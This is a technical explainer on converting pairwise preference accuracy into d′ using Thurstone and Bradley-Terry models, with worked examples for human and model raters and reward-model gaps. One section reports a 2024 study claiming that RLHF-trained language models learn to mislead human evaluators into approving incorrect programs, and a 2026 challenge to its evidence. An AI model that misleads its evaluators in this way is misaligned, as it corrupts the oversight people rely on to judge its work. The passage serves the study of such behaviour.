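# Converting pairwise preference accuracy into d′ under Thurstonian assumptions

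## What d′ measures and when a preference label can be scored as correct

Signal detection theory is a set of statistical methods that measure how well someone tells two kinds of things apart when the evidence is noisy. It dates from the 1950s, and Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces it from engineers' work on noisy communication channels to experiments on sight and hearing, and later to memory research, baggage screening and medical diagnosis. Its main measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from each kind, divided by the spread of that evidence. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell the two kinds apart.

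d′ can also describe a rater, meaning a person or model that judges a language model's responses. Suppose a rater sees 200 answers one at a time, half of them correct, and approves 80 of the 100 correct answers and 40 of the 100 incorrect ones. The rater is right on 140 of the 200, or 70%. The rater then sees 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and picks the correct one in 78. These percentages alone do not show whether the rater is better at comparing answers than at judging them one at a time, because the tasks differ in whether a correct answer is always present. Comparing the two performances requires a common scale, usually d′.

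### Judging one response at a time

In a single-response judgement, which psychologists call a yes/no task, the rater sees one response and approves or rejects it. Signal detection theory assumes that the rater's evidence that the response is correct can be summed up in a single number. The rater approves the response if this number exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with observable evidence, in which a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a checklist. The score is the evidence and 10 is the criterion. A rater's evidence usually can't be observed, so an experimenter has to infer its properties from the rater's decisions.

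Evidence varies from one response to the next because some incorrect answers look convincing, some correct ones look clumsy, and a human rater's attention drifts. The theory therefore models the evidence with two distributions, one for correct responses and one for incorrect responses. In the standard version, both are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct responses that the rater approves, which is the part of the correct-response distribution above the criterion. The false-approval rate, F, which most of the literature calls the false-alarm rate, is the share of incorrect responses that the rater approves.

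Turning these shares into distances requires two functions. Φ takes a standard normal score, a number of standard deviations from the mean, and returns the probability of a value below it. Its inverse, z, goes the other way. Thus Φ(0.84) is about 0.80, and z(0.80) is about 0.84. The formula for d′ is

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The rater in the example has H = 0.80 and F = 0.40. Since 80% of the evidence from correct answers lies above the criterion, the criterion is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean for correct answers. Since only 40% of the evidence from incorrect answers lies above it, the criterion is 0.25 standard deviations above the mean for incorrect answers. The distance between the two means, d′, is therefore 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09.

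A stricter rater with the same ability would approve fewer answers of both kinds. The following table shows the effect of changing only the criterion of the rater in the example. The criterion is given in standard deviations above the mean for incorrect answers, and the last column assumes half the answers are correct.

| Criterion | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
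| −0.25 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | −0.75 | 1.09 | 70% |
| 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.11 | −0.16 | −1.25 | 1.09 | 67% |

Each step of half a standard deviation lowers both z(H) and z(F) by 0.5, so their difference, d′, stays the same. The share of correct decisions changes, even though the rater's ability to tell good answers from bad does not.

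This result depends on the two distributions being normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ shifts with the criterion if either condition fails, and they regard equal width as the more doubtful condition. A single pair of H and F cannot be used to test these conditions, because the model fits two quantities, d′ and the criterion, to two numbers, so the fit is always exact. Testing them requires graded ratings, which show how H and F change together as the cutoff between approval and rejection moves.

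A rater who approves every correct response has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ has no finite value. One standard correction is to add half a response to each of the four counts (correct approved, correct rejected, incorrect approved and incorrect rejected). In Landy's worked example, 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60 give a d′ of 1.169, which the correction lowers to 1.147.

Researchers now apply the same formula to language models themselves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses it to study when models act, counting an action as a hit if the model should have acted and a false alarm if not. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) also gives a version for evidence distributions with unequal spread.

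*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a real single-response task for human raters. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model correctly solved a given problem. They could write and run their own test cases. The outside check was a set of unit tests, which automatically run a program on a given input and compare its output with the right one. To count as correct, a program had to pass every test for its problem, 34 on average. The programs came from two versions of the model, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people rate highly. On problems that both versions had failed, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier version's programs.

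That figure is a false-approval rate (F), with a z of about −0.54. Calculating d′ also requires the matching hit rate (H). A rater who approved 29.6% of all programs, good and bad, would have the same F and a d′ of 0. Wen and colleagues also partly set the students' criterion. The students rated their confidence that a program was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. If they had counted only answers of 100%, H and F would both have been lower.

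The paper's larger claim, that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code had cut off the ends of roughly a third of the programming problems, so the model did not see them in full. They object to how the model was trained. They did not repeat the human evaluations or challenge the use of unit tests to score approvals.

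### Choosing between two responses

In a pairwise choice, the rater sees one better and one worse response and must pick one. Psychologists call this task two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC. The pairwise accuracy, p, is the share of choices in which the rater picks the better response, and guessing gives a p of 0.5. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, each response produces its own evidence, and the rater picks the response with more. The rater does not need a criterion for whether a response is good enough, so a lenient rater and a severe one can have the same p, although either may still favour whichever response comes first.

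The idea of comparing two noisy quantities predates signal detection theory. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed an equation for judgements such as which of two handwriting specimens is better. People who compare the same two specimens several times do not always give the same answer, and Thurstone concluded that the impression each specimen makes must fluctuate. His law relates the share of judgements favouring one specimen to the average and spread of each specimen's impressions, and to the correlation between the two impressions' fluctuations within one judgement.

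Thurstone's general model has too many unknowns for most purposes, and he listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that the evidence from each response is normally distributed, with equal variances and no correlation between the two.

Thurstone defined the scale's units as those that make a single observer's impressions normally distributed. For a group of observers who each judge once, however, normality is a real assumption, and Thurstone thought it safe only if the group was not split over particular features of the specimens. Preference datasets often pool the choices of many raters. If some raters prefer brevity and others prefer detail, the pooled evidence may well be far from normal.

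A rater in a generous mood may think better of both responses, which makes the correlation between their perceived qualities positive. A contrast effect, in which a very good response makes the other look worse than it would alone, can make the correlation negative. Thurstone expected this effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting, and set the correlation to zero. He was more guarded about assuming equal variance, accepting the assumption for rough measurement but warning that it "should not be made without experimental test."

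Applying Case V to preference labels also changes what the spread refers to. Thurstone's spread described one observer's repeated judgments of a single specimen. In a preference dataset, each pair may appear only once or a few times, so the distribution for "incorrect responses" has to cover many different responses, from a program that crashes on its first line to one that fails only on very large inputs. The resulting d′ depends on both the rater and the set of responses, so the same rater will have a higher d′ on a set whose errors are easier to see.

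Under Case V, d′ equals √2 times z(p). The rater who picked the correct answer in 78 of 100 pairs therefore has a d′ of about 1.09, the same as in the single-response judgements. If the assumptions hold, this rater is equally sensitive when comparing answers and when judging them one at a time, and the gap between 70% and 78% comes from the difference between the tasks.

Reward models score responses so that developers can train a language model towards higher scores. Most are based on the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of Case V. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j as σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the responses' scores and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve much like Φ.

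### What makes a preference label correct

A preference label records which response a rater picked. It has an accuracy only when something outside the rater settles which response is better.

Researchers can build pairs in which one response is known to be better, so that a preference label can be scored as correct. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* For factual questions, they had a language model write two answers to the same prompt, then planted one to three errors by hand in one of them, such as a wrong name or date. They tried to leave the style unchanged so that a rater would have to judge the facts. For programming, they paired a reference solution to each of 310 competition problems with a failed solution from GPT-4. For arithmetic, they paired the official answer to each of 116 school problems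 with a wrong answer from GPT-4o.

Such standards can be wrong. Findeis and colleagues checked the arithmetic problems against errors publicly reported in the source dataset and found that two of the 116 official answers were wrong and the supposedly wrong answers were right. They then solved the remaining problems by hand and found no further mistakes. Their tool-using AI raters had consistently picked the right answers in the two mislabeled pairs, but these choices were scored as errors. Two pairs in 116 hardly affect an average, but they could account for most of a very good rater's recorded mistakes.

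A standard also covers only the quality it checks. Unit tests check whether a program works, but not whether it is readable. A rater who prefers a readable program with a small bug to an ugly one that works is wrong by that standard, though the choice may be defensible by another. For many prompts, such as political questions on which people differ, there may be no outside standard, in which case p is undefined and can't be converted to d′.

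Findeis and colleagues report agreement with ground-truth labels, which they note equals accuracy at predicting the correct ranking. This holds when the labels come from planted errors or unit tests. In some datasets, however, the "ground truth" is the judgement of other human raters, so the score measures how often raters agree with one another rather than how often they are correct.

People's evaluations can match each other considerably better than they match the truth. In the programming study, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between different people's evaluations, against 0.49 between people's evaluations and actual correctness. In their pilot work, evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided large or complicated inputs, which may explain the gap. A program that handled easy inputs but failed on hard ones could pass all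 of these tests, and the evaluators would then agree on the wrong answer.

Agreement can also be lower than accuracy. Two raters who are each right in 80% of pairs, with independent errors, agree in 68% of pairs, because both are right in 64% and both are wrong in 4%. Converting 0.68 instead of 0.80 would give a d′ of 0.66, when the correct value is 1.19. Conversely, two raters who always pick the longer response agree every time, and their 100% agreement would convert to an infinite d′ even if the longer response were better in only half of the pairs.

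## From 76 correct choices in 100 pairs to a d′ of 1.0

Suppose a rater picks the correct response in 76 of 100 pairs, so p is 0.76. Under Case V, this corresponds to a d′ of 1.00.

### Where the √2 comes from

Evidence has no natural zero point or unit, so we can set the average evidence from incorrect responses to 0 and use the standard deviation of the evidence from a single response as the unit. The average for correct responses is then d′, and the standard deviation is 1 for both kinds of response.

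In a pairwise choice, the evidence difference is the evidence from the correct response minus the evidence from the incorrect one. The rater picks the correct response whenever this difference is above zero. The mean difference is d′ − 0, or d′.

The difference varies more than either part does, because an unusually clumsy correct response lowers it and so does an unusually convincing incorrect one. When the two vary independently, their variances add, even though one quantity is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, so its mean and standard deviation describe it completely.

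Zero lies d′/√2 standard deviations below the mean of the difference. The probability that the difference is above zero is therefore

p = Φ(d′/√2).

Solving for d′ gives

d′ = √2 · z(p).

For p = 0.76, z(p) is 0.706, and 1.414 × 0.706 = 1.00.

The factor of √2 comes from Case V. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the more general version of Thurstone's model, which divides the distance between the two means by √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), where σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations for the two items. The divisor is √2 when both equal 1. It also changes if the evidence from the two responses in a pair is positively correlated.

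Vision researchers often use a d′ of 1 as a threshold. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defines an observer's threshold as the signal strength at which d′ is 1, equivalent to about 76% correct for an unbiased observer choosing which of two intervals contained the signal. The older 75% threshold corresponds to a d′ of 0.95.

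### The same rater judging one response at a time

A d′ of 1 also predicts how this rater would do on single responses, if the evidence is the same in both tasks. The prediction depends on the rater's criterion. With a neutral criterion, which lies halfway between the two means and half a standard deviation from each, the rater approves Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the correct responses and rejects 69% of the incorrect ones.

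The rater is thus right in 76% of pairs but only 69% of single judgements. A pair gives the rater more information per decision, because the rater has evidence from two responses and knows that exactly one is correct.

If the same rater is lenient and approves 90% of correct responses, z(H) is 1.28. Subtracting the d′ of 1.00 gives z(F) = 0.28, so the rater approves about 61% of incorrect responses. If the rater is strict and approves only 10% of incorrect responses, they would approve about 39% of correct ones.

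### Three numbers for one performance

Two other common calculations give different numbers for the same 76 correct choices, and both are easy to mistake for d′.

One of them treats the pairwise choice as a yes/no task about position. Suppose the better response comes second in 50 of the 100 pairs. The researcher counts a choice of "second" as a hit in those pairs and as a false alarm in the other 50. If the rater has no preference for either position, the result is 38 hits and 12 false alarms, so the hit rate is 0.76 and the false-alarm rate is 0.24. The formula z(H) − z(F) then gives 0.706 + 0.706 = 1.41.

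This figure is too high by a factor of √2. When the second response is better, the evidence for the second minus the evidence for the first has a mean of d′. When the first is better, the mean is −d′. The two means are 2d′ apart and the standard deviation is √2, so the formula gives 2d′/√2 = √2 · d′. Landy reaches the same result geometrically, by plotting the evidence from the two positions on two axes and measuring the distance between the centres of the two clouds of points. Dividing by √2 recovers the d′ of single judgements. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, describes this step as the standard way to make the two tasks comparable. The √2 therefore multiplies z(p) but divides z(H) − z(F), so someone who remembers only that forced choice needs a √2 can easily apply it the wrong way round.

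The other number comes from preference scaling. Researchers who use Thurstone's model to place many items on one quality scale can choose any unit, because the choice doesn't affect the items' order or relative distances. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, give each item a variance of one half, so that the difference between two items has a standard deviation of 1 and the √2 disappears from the equations. The distance between two items is then z(p), or 0.71 in the example. They note that multiplying by √2 converts their scale to standard deviations of a single item.

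| Calculation | Value for p = 0.76 | Unit | To get d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z(p) | 0.71 | Standard deviation of the evidence difference | Multiply by √2 |
| √2 · z(p) | 1.00 | Standard deviation of one response's evidence | Already d′ |
| z(H) − z(F), scored by position | 1.41 | Standard deviation of the evidence difference, with the means 2d′ apart | Divide by √2 |

If two raters each pick the better response in 76% of pairs, but one result is reported as "d′ = 1.41" and the other as "scale difference = 0.71", a reader could wrongly conclude that the first rater is twice as sensitive.

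Task names can also mislead, because the right formula depends on how many responses the rater sees before deciding. OpenWetWare's *Beauchamp:dprime*, a page from a laboratory's online notebook, uses "two-alternative forced choice" for a task in which the participant sees one stimulus and answers true or false. Its formula, z(H) − z(F) with no √2, is right for that task because each trial provides only one source of evidence. Someone who relied on the name and applied √2 · z(p) to a neutral rater's 69% accuracy would get a d′ of about 0.7 instead of 1.

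### Pairwise accuracy as an area

Pairwise accuracy is also linked to single judgements through the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and this link does not require normal distributions. The curve shows how a rater's hit rate (H, on the vertical axis) and false-approval rate (F, on the horizontal axis) change together as the criterion moves. A very strict rater, who approves almost nothing, is near the bottom left corner, and a very lenient one is near the top right. For a rater who can't tell good responses from bad, the curve is the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. For a perfect rater, the area is 1.

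By the area theorem, the area under this curve equals the share of pairs in which an unbiased rater picks the better response. The rater with 76 correct choices in 100 should therefore have a single-judgement curve with an area of about 0.76. *Triangles in ROC space* (Macmillan and Creelman, 1996) credits the theorem to a 1964 paper by Green.

Landy sketches a proof that the area under the curve equals p. If the criterion is placed exactly at the evidence of a randomly chosen correct response, the chance that a random incorrect response has less evidence is 1 − F at that criterion. Averaging this chance over all correct responses gives p. The area under the curve is the same average, which can be seen by dividing it into thin horizontal strips, one for each criterion. The height of each strip is the share of correct responses whose evidence lies at that criterion, and its width, from the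 curve to the right-hand edge, is 1 − F. The areas of the strips therefore add up to p.

This argument holds for distributions of any shape. But it requires that the evidence from the two responses in a pair is independent, and that the rater gets the same evidence from each response as they would if they saw it alone.

The theorem lets a researcher estimate pairwise accuracy without showing anyone a pair. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) used one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal. The reader had rated each scan from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Hanley and McNeil compared every abnormal scan with every normal one, 2,958 pairs in all, and counted how often the abnormal scan had the higher rating, with ties counting as half. The result was 89.3%, which equals the area under the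 ROC curve when straight lines join its points. A smooth curve based on normal distributions had an area of 91.1%. They attribute the gap to the coarse five-point scale, which produces many ties. They also cite a recognition memory experiment by Green and Moses in which the area from ratings matched the accuracy of real forced choices.

Combining the theorem with the conversion gives

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

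where AUC is the area under the curve. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, a study from November 2026, applies this formula to language models. Laubrock asked six models, before and after post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant), whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The evidence was the difference between the log probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers, and the area came from how this difference ranked the AI texts against the human ones. The method works even when a model gives nearly the same answer to every text, because the probabilities behind the answers can still differ. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average across the model families. Some values were negative, which means that the models tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

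### Is p enough?

There is a good case for reporting only that the rater was right in 76% of pairs. That figure is a count and needs no theory of evidence, whereas converting it to d′ adds an assumption about the distributions without adding any data. Macmillan and Creelman write that unbiased performance in forced choice can be "defined and measured without any theoretical assumptions", and the area theorem extends this to a full ROC curve. Acoustics Today (2021) likewise describes the area under that curve as a measure of sensitivity free of both bias and distributional assumptions.

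The assumption of normal, equally variable evidence can be badly wrong. A rater might look only for definite errors, finding one in 52% of incorrect responses and never in a correct response. This rater spots the error in 52% of pairs and guesses in the rest, so p is 0.52 + 0.48/2 = 0.76. The formula again gives a d′ of 1.00, which predicts 69% correct in single judgements with a neutral criterion. But if the rater approves every response in which they find no error, the hit rate is 100% and the false-approval rate is 48%, so they are right 76% of the time when half the responses are correct. A rater who fit the assumption and had a d′ of 1 would have to approve 61% of incorrect responses to approve 90% of correct ones. The predictions from d′ fail for the error-spotting rater, but the area theorem still holds, because the area under that rater's ROC curve, drawn with straight lines, is exactly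 0.76.

The conversion works whenever some stretching of the evidence scale would make both distributions normal and equally wide, so the normality assumption is weaker than it first appears. Macmillan and Creelman ask the reader to imagine the distributions drawn on a rubber sheet. Stretching the sheet sideways, more in some places than in others, changes their shapes but not the hit and false-alarm rates. It also doesn't change which of two responses has more evidence, so p stays the same. Skewed evidence may meet the condition, but the error-spotter's evidence can't, because it takes only two values and no stretching will turn two values into a normal distribution.

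Under the assumption, d′ can be used to predict performance on a task the rater has not done. Suppose a developer uses the rater to filter 1,000 responses, of which 200 are correct. The lenient version of the rater would approve 180 correct responses and about 490 incorrect ones, so 27% of the approved responses would be correct. The strict version would approve about 78 correct responses and 80 incorrect ones, so 49% would be correct. A p of 0.76 alone is not enough to make this forecast, because it doesn't specify how approvals of correct responses trade off against approvals of incorrect ones.

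A researcher also needs some assumption to compare pairwise choices with an existing set of yes/no approvals, because a single pair of H and F fixes only one point on the ROC curve. Many psychologists hoped to avoid this with A′, which uses triangles to estimate the area under the curve from one point. Macmillan and Creelman sampled 40 of the 403 articles that cited the main papers on triangle-based measures. Of the 28 that applied these measures to data, 89% justified using them by saying they were nonparametric or free of distributional assumptions. But Macmillan and Creelman show that A′ behaves as if the evidence followed a logistic distribution at low sensitivity and a rectangular one at high sensitivity. In an example by Stanislaw and Todorov with a d′ of 2, the area is 0.92 under the normal model but 0.89 using A′.

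d′ is also better suited than percentages to measuring distances. Raising p from 0.76 to 0.86 raises d′ by 0.53, but raising it from 0.86 to 0.96 raises d′ by 0.95, because the last errors are the hardest to remove. Under Case V, distances in d′ add up, while percentages have no such simple rule. If response A is one unit better than B, and B is one unit better than C, then A is two units better than C, and a rater should prefer A to C in 92% of comparisons.

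Hanley and McNeil defend the normal model because it fits large amounts of data from perception experiments and medical imaging reasonably well. Those data don't cover people checking program code or factual claims, who may work more like the error-spotter. It is probably safest to report p and the number of pairs first, since anyone can calculate d′ from them, and to add d′ when a comparison or prediction requires it.

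### Sampling error and perfect scores

A different set of 100 pairs would probably not give exactly 76 correct choices. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of pairs. Here it is 0.043. Converting this to the d′ scale requires the slope of Φ at z(p), which is φ(z(p)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Dividing by the slope turns a small change in p into a change in z(p), and multiplying by √2 turns that into a change in d′:

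standard error of d′ ≈ √2 · √(p(1 − p)/N) / φ(z(p)).

For 76 correct choices in 100, φ(0.706) is 0.311, and the standard error of d′ is 1.414 × 0.043/0.311, or about 0.19. An approximate 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from 0.6 to 1.4, which covers both a fairly weak rater and a rather good one. A second rater with 86 correct choices on a separate set of 100 pairs would not clearly be better, because the difference in d′ would be 0.53 with a standard error of 0.29. Reducing the first rater's standard error to 0.1 would take about 380 pairs.

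The table below shows how d′ and its standard error change with p. The last column gives the share of correct decisions in single judgements with a neutral criterion.

| p | d′ | Standard error with 100 pairs | Right single judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 57% |
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 69% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.24 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.30 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.53 | 95% |

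The standard error of d′ grows as accuracy approaches 100% because Φ flattens out there, so a difference of one or two correct choices changes d′ a lot. The approximation also becomes poor when there are only a few errors.

The formula applies to independent pairs. It would greatly understate the error of an area calculated by comparing every correct response with every incorrect one, because each response then appears in many comparisons. Hanley and McNeil calculated a standard error of 0.032 for the area from the 109 scans, whereas treating their 2,958 comparisons as independent would have given 0.006. The same problem arises in a preference dataset if several raters judge the same pairs or one response appears in several pairs. A researcher should then estimate the error by resampling whole groups of related choices.

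A perfect score on pairs needs a correction, just as it does in single judgements. The log-linear correction used there also works for pairs. It adds half a correct choice and half an incorrect one, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101, and d′ becomes 3.65. For the rater with 76 correct choices, it lowers d′ only from 1.00 to 0.99.

The main evidence for the log-linear correction comes from simulated yes/no tasks. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared it with a rule that changes only perfect or zero scores, replacing a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N). The study ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination of d′, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, and any bias was always an underestimate of d′, whereas the other rule could err in either direction. The largest errors came from extreme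 criteria. With a true d′ of 1, 100 trials and an observer who said yes to 95% of the noise trials, the rule for extreme scores gave an average estimate of 0.56.

An unbiased pairwise choice has no such criterion, so these results don't directly apply to it. For paired comparisons, Tsukida and Gupta also recommend adding half a count when a correction is needed, but they note that no value is best in general. Laubrock limits the area to 1 − 1/(2m), where m is the number of texts in the smaller class. This caps d′ at 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements and at 4.54 for 748.

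With such caps, a corrected perfect score depends mostly on the size of the test. Under the log-linear correction, a perfect record gives a d′ of 2.80 for 20 pairs, 3.65 for 100 and 4.65 for 1,000. The scoring method also affects the result. If a researcher scores 100 perfect choices by position, with 50 pairs in each order, adds half a response to each of the four counts and divides the difference in z-scores by √2, d′ is 3.30 instead of 3.65.

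When a rater gets all 100 pairs right, a lower limit on d′ is more informative. A rater whose true accuracy was 97% would do this about 5% of the time, so a perfect record supports a d′ of at least about 2.7. It sets no upper limit, because a rater with a true d′ of 3 would have a perfect record on about 18% of such tests, and a much better rater would have one nearly every time.

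## Reading a Bradley-Terry reward gap as d′

A reward model gives each response a score, and a researcher can convert the difference between two scores into d′. Suppose a reward model scores one answer 2.40 and another 1.25, so that the reward gap, Δr, is 1.15. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers the first answer is σ(1.15), or 0.76, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. If the first answer is also the correct one, this matches the rater with 76 correct choices in 100, and the gap corresponds to a d′ of 1.00. In general,

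d′ = √2 · z(σ(Δr)).

The reward gap is in units of log-odds because of how developers train the model. Each training example is a pair of responses, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. As Lambert explains, training minimises the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over these pairs. This penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.27 when the chosen response leads by 1.15 and 1.43 when it trails by 1.15. If raters split 76 to 24 over a pair, the average penalty is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of that split, ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15.

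Adding the same number to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, but doubling every score doubles the gap. This raises the implied accuracy from 76% to 91%, even though the ranking of responses stays the same. The conversion therefore fails if someone has rescaled the scores since training.

### Why no single constant converts Δr into d′

The table below applies the formula to four levels of accuracy.

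| p | Δr | d′ | d′/Δr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.29 | 0.72 |

The ratio falls because the logistic curve approaches 100% more slowly than the normal curve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each extra unit of gap divides a small error rate by about 2.7, however large the gap is, whereas under Case V each extra unit of d′ cuts the error rate by a larger factor than the one before. The same improvement in accuracy near 100% therefore requires a larger increase in gap than in d′. For example, doubling the gap from 4.60 to 9.20 raises d′ only from 3.29 to about 5.25.

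People nevertheless often use one of at least three constants, each of which makes the logistic and normal curves agree in a different respect.

The constant 0.886 gives the logistic function and Φ(d′/√2) the same slope at zero. Their slopes there are 1/4 and about 0.282, so a small reward gap has the same effect on accuracy as a d′ of 0.25/0.282 = 0.886 times its size. Multiplying the gap by 0.886 works well for raters not far above chance, and even at 75% accuracy it overestimates d′ by only 2%.

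The constant 0.831 comes from educational testing, where statisticians approximate Φ(x) by σ(1.702x), which differs from it by less than one percentage point everywhere. Setting d′/√2 equal to Δr/1.702 gives d′ = 0.831Δr. This conversion suits a researcher who wants one rough rule for all accuracies, and it is most exact when accuracy is about 89%.

The constant 0.780 gives the evidence difference the same standard deviation in both models. That standard deviation is originally π/√3, or 1.81, for a standard logistic distribution and √2, or 1.41, for Case V. Tsukida and Gupta, who match the models this way, point out that the logistic curve is then slightly steeper in the middle and has fatter tails, so the Bradley-Terry model gives smaller differences than Thurstone's for accuracies near 50% and larger ones near 100%.

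| Method | p = 0.60 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.81 | 3.29 |
| 0.886 × Δr | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 4.07 |
| 0.831 × Δr | 0.34 | 0.91 | 1.83 | 3.82 |
| 0.780 × Δr | 0.32 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 3.58 |

For a gap of 1.15, the constants give d′ values from 0.90 to 1.02. That range is narrower than the standard error of 0.19 for an estimate from 100 pairs, so the choice of constant matters little there. It matters more for very accurate raters. At 99% accuracy, the 1.702 rule gives a d′ of 3.82, which implies an error rate of 0.35% instead of 1%. The exact formula takes one line of code, so the constants are mainly useful for mental arithmetic.

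### How well each model fits real comparisons

A single pair of responses can't show whether the logistic or the normal curve is right, because either can reproduce any accuracy. The two models give different predictions only when they combine comparisons. Suppose a rater prefers A to B in 76% of comparisons and B to C in 76%. The Bradley-Terry model adds the gaps and predicts that the rater will prefer A to C 90.9% of the time. Case V adds the d′ values and predicts 92.1%. Even if a researcher knew the first two percentages exactly, they would need about 4,400 comparisons of A with C for an 80% chance of telling these predictions apart at the 5% significance level.

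Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives real counts for trying this. In a survey, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. These choices have no correct answer, so the data can test only the shape of the curve. Among students who had a preference, London beat Paris by 186 to 91 and Paris beat Stockholm by 203 to 70. From these counts, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 85.6% would prefer London to Stockholm, and Case V predicts 86.4%. The actual count was 250 to 34, or 88.0%.

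Replacing Paris with Barcelona, Milan or St. Gallen as the link gives Bradley-Terry predictions from 81.8% to 86.1% and Case V predictions from 82.4% to 86.9%. Case V is always closer to the observed 88.0%, but by less than one percentage point, while each model's predictions vary by more than four points depending on the linking university. The observed value has a standard error of about two points, so these data are weak evidence for either curve.

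Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also write that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, discusses a large set of paired comparisons published by the zoologist Richard Dawkins in 1969. Both models fitted the data very well, and so did Dawkins's own model, in which the evidence difference follows a sharply peaked Laplace distribution. For the rater who prefers A to B and B to C in 76% of comparisons, Dawkins's model predicts 88% for A over C. A good fit to pairwise choices is therefore only weak support for any one of these models.

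### Noise that produces the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater chooses one response over another, but it doesn't describe the rater's evidence. To use it to predict judgements of single responses, a researcher must also assume how the evidence from each response varies.

The best-known choice is the Gumbel distribution, which Yellott calls the double exponential. A standard Gumbel variable X has

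P(X ≤ x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ).

The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.577 and a variance of π²/6, so its standard deviation is about 1.28. Unlike the normal distribution, it has a long right tail. If the evidence for each response is its score plus independent standard Gumbel noise, the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution. A rater who picks the response with more evidence then follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

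Suppose a correct response has 19 independent signs of quality and an incorrect one has 6. Their strengths all follow the same distribution, and the rater judges each response only by its strongest sign. The strongest of the 25 signs is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the correct response with probability 19/25, or 0.76. The odds are 19 to 6, which gives a Bradley-Terry reward gap of ln(19/6) = 1.15. This result holds for any distribution of strengths, and the evidence scale can be stretched so that the strength of each response's strongest sign follows a Gumbel distribution.

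Hamilton and colleagues credit a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh with a general account of this kind, which assumes that a sensation arises from many independent signals. If the sensation is the sum or average of the signals, it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, which leads to Thurstone's model. If only the largest signal counts, the sensation follows an extreme value distribution, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model. This distribution is approximately Gumbel when the signals are normal, lognormal, logistic or exponential.

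Thompson and Singh tie the choice of noise to how a rater works. A rater who forms an overall impression of an essay from many small reactions may be closer to the sum, while one who is won over by a single brilliant paragraph may be closer to the maximum. Their account is only a possible explanation of each model, and a good fit to pairwise choices doesn't confirm it.

Gumbel noise also gives d′ two possible meanings. The first is the distance between the two means in standard deviations of one response's evidence, which is Δr/1.28, or 0.780Δr. The second is the d′ that a rater with normal evidence would need to reach the same accuracy. For the gap of 1.15, the first is 0.90 and the second, from the formula based on accuracy, is 1.00. Anyone who reports a d′ from a reward gap should say which they mean. The second is easier to compare with d′ from human choices.

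### Why pairwise labels do not reveal the noise

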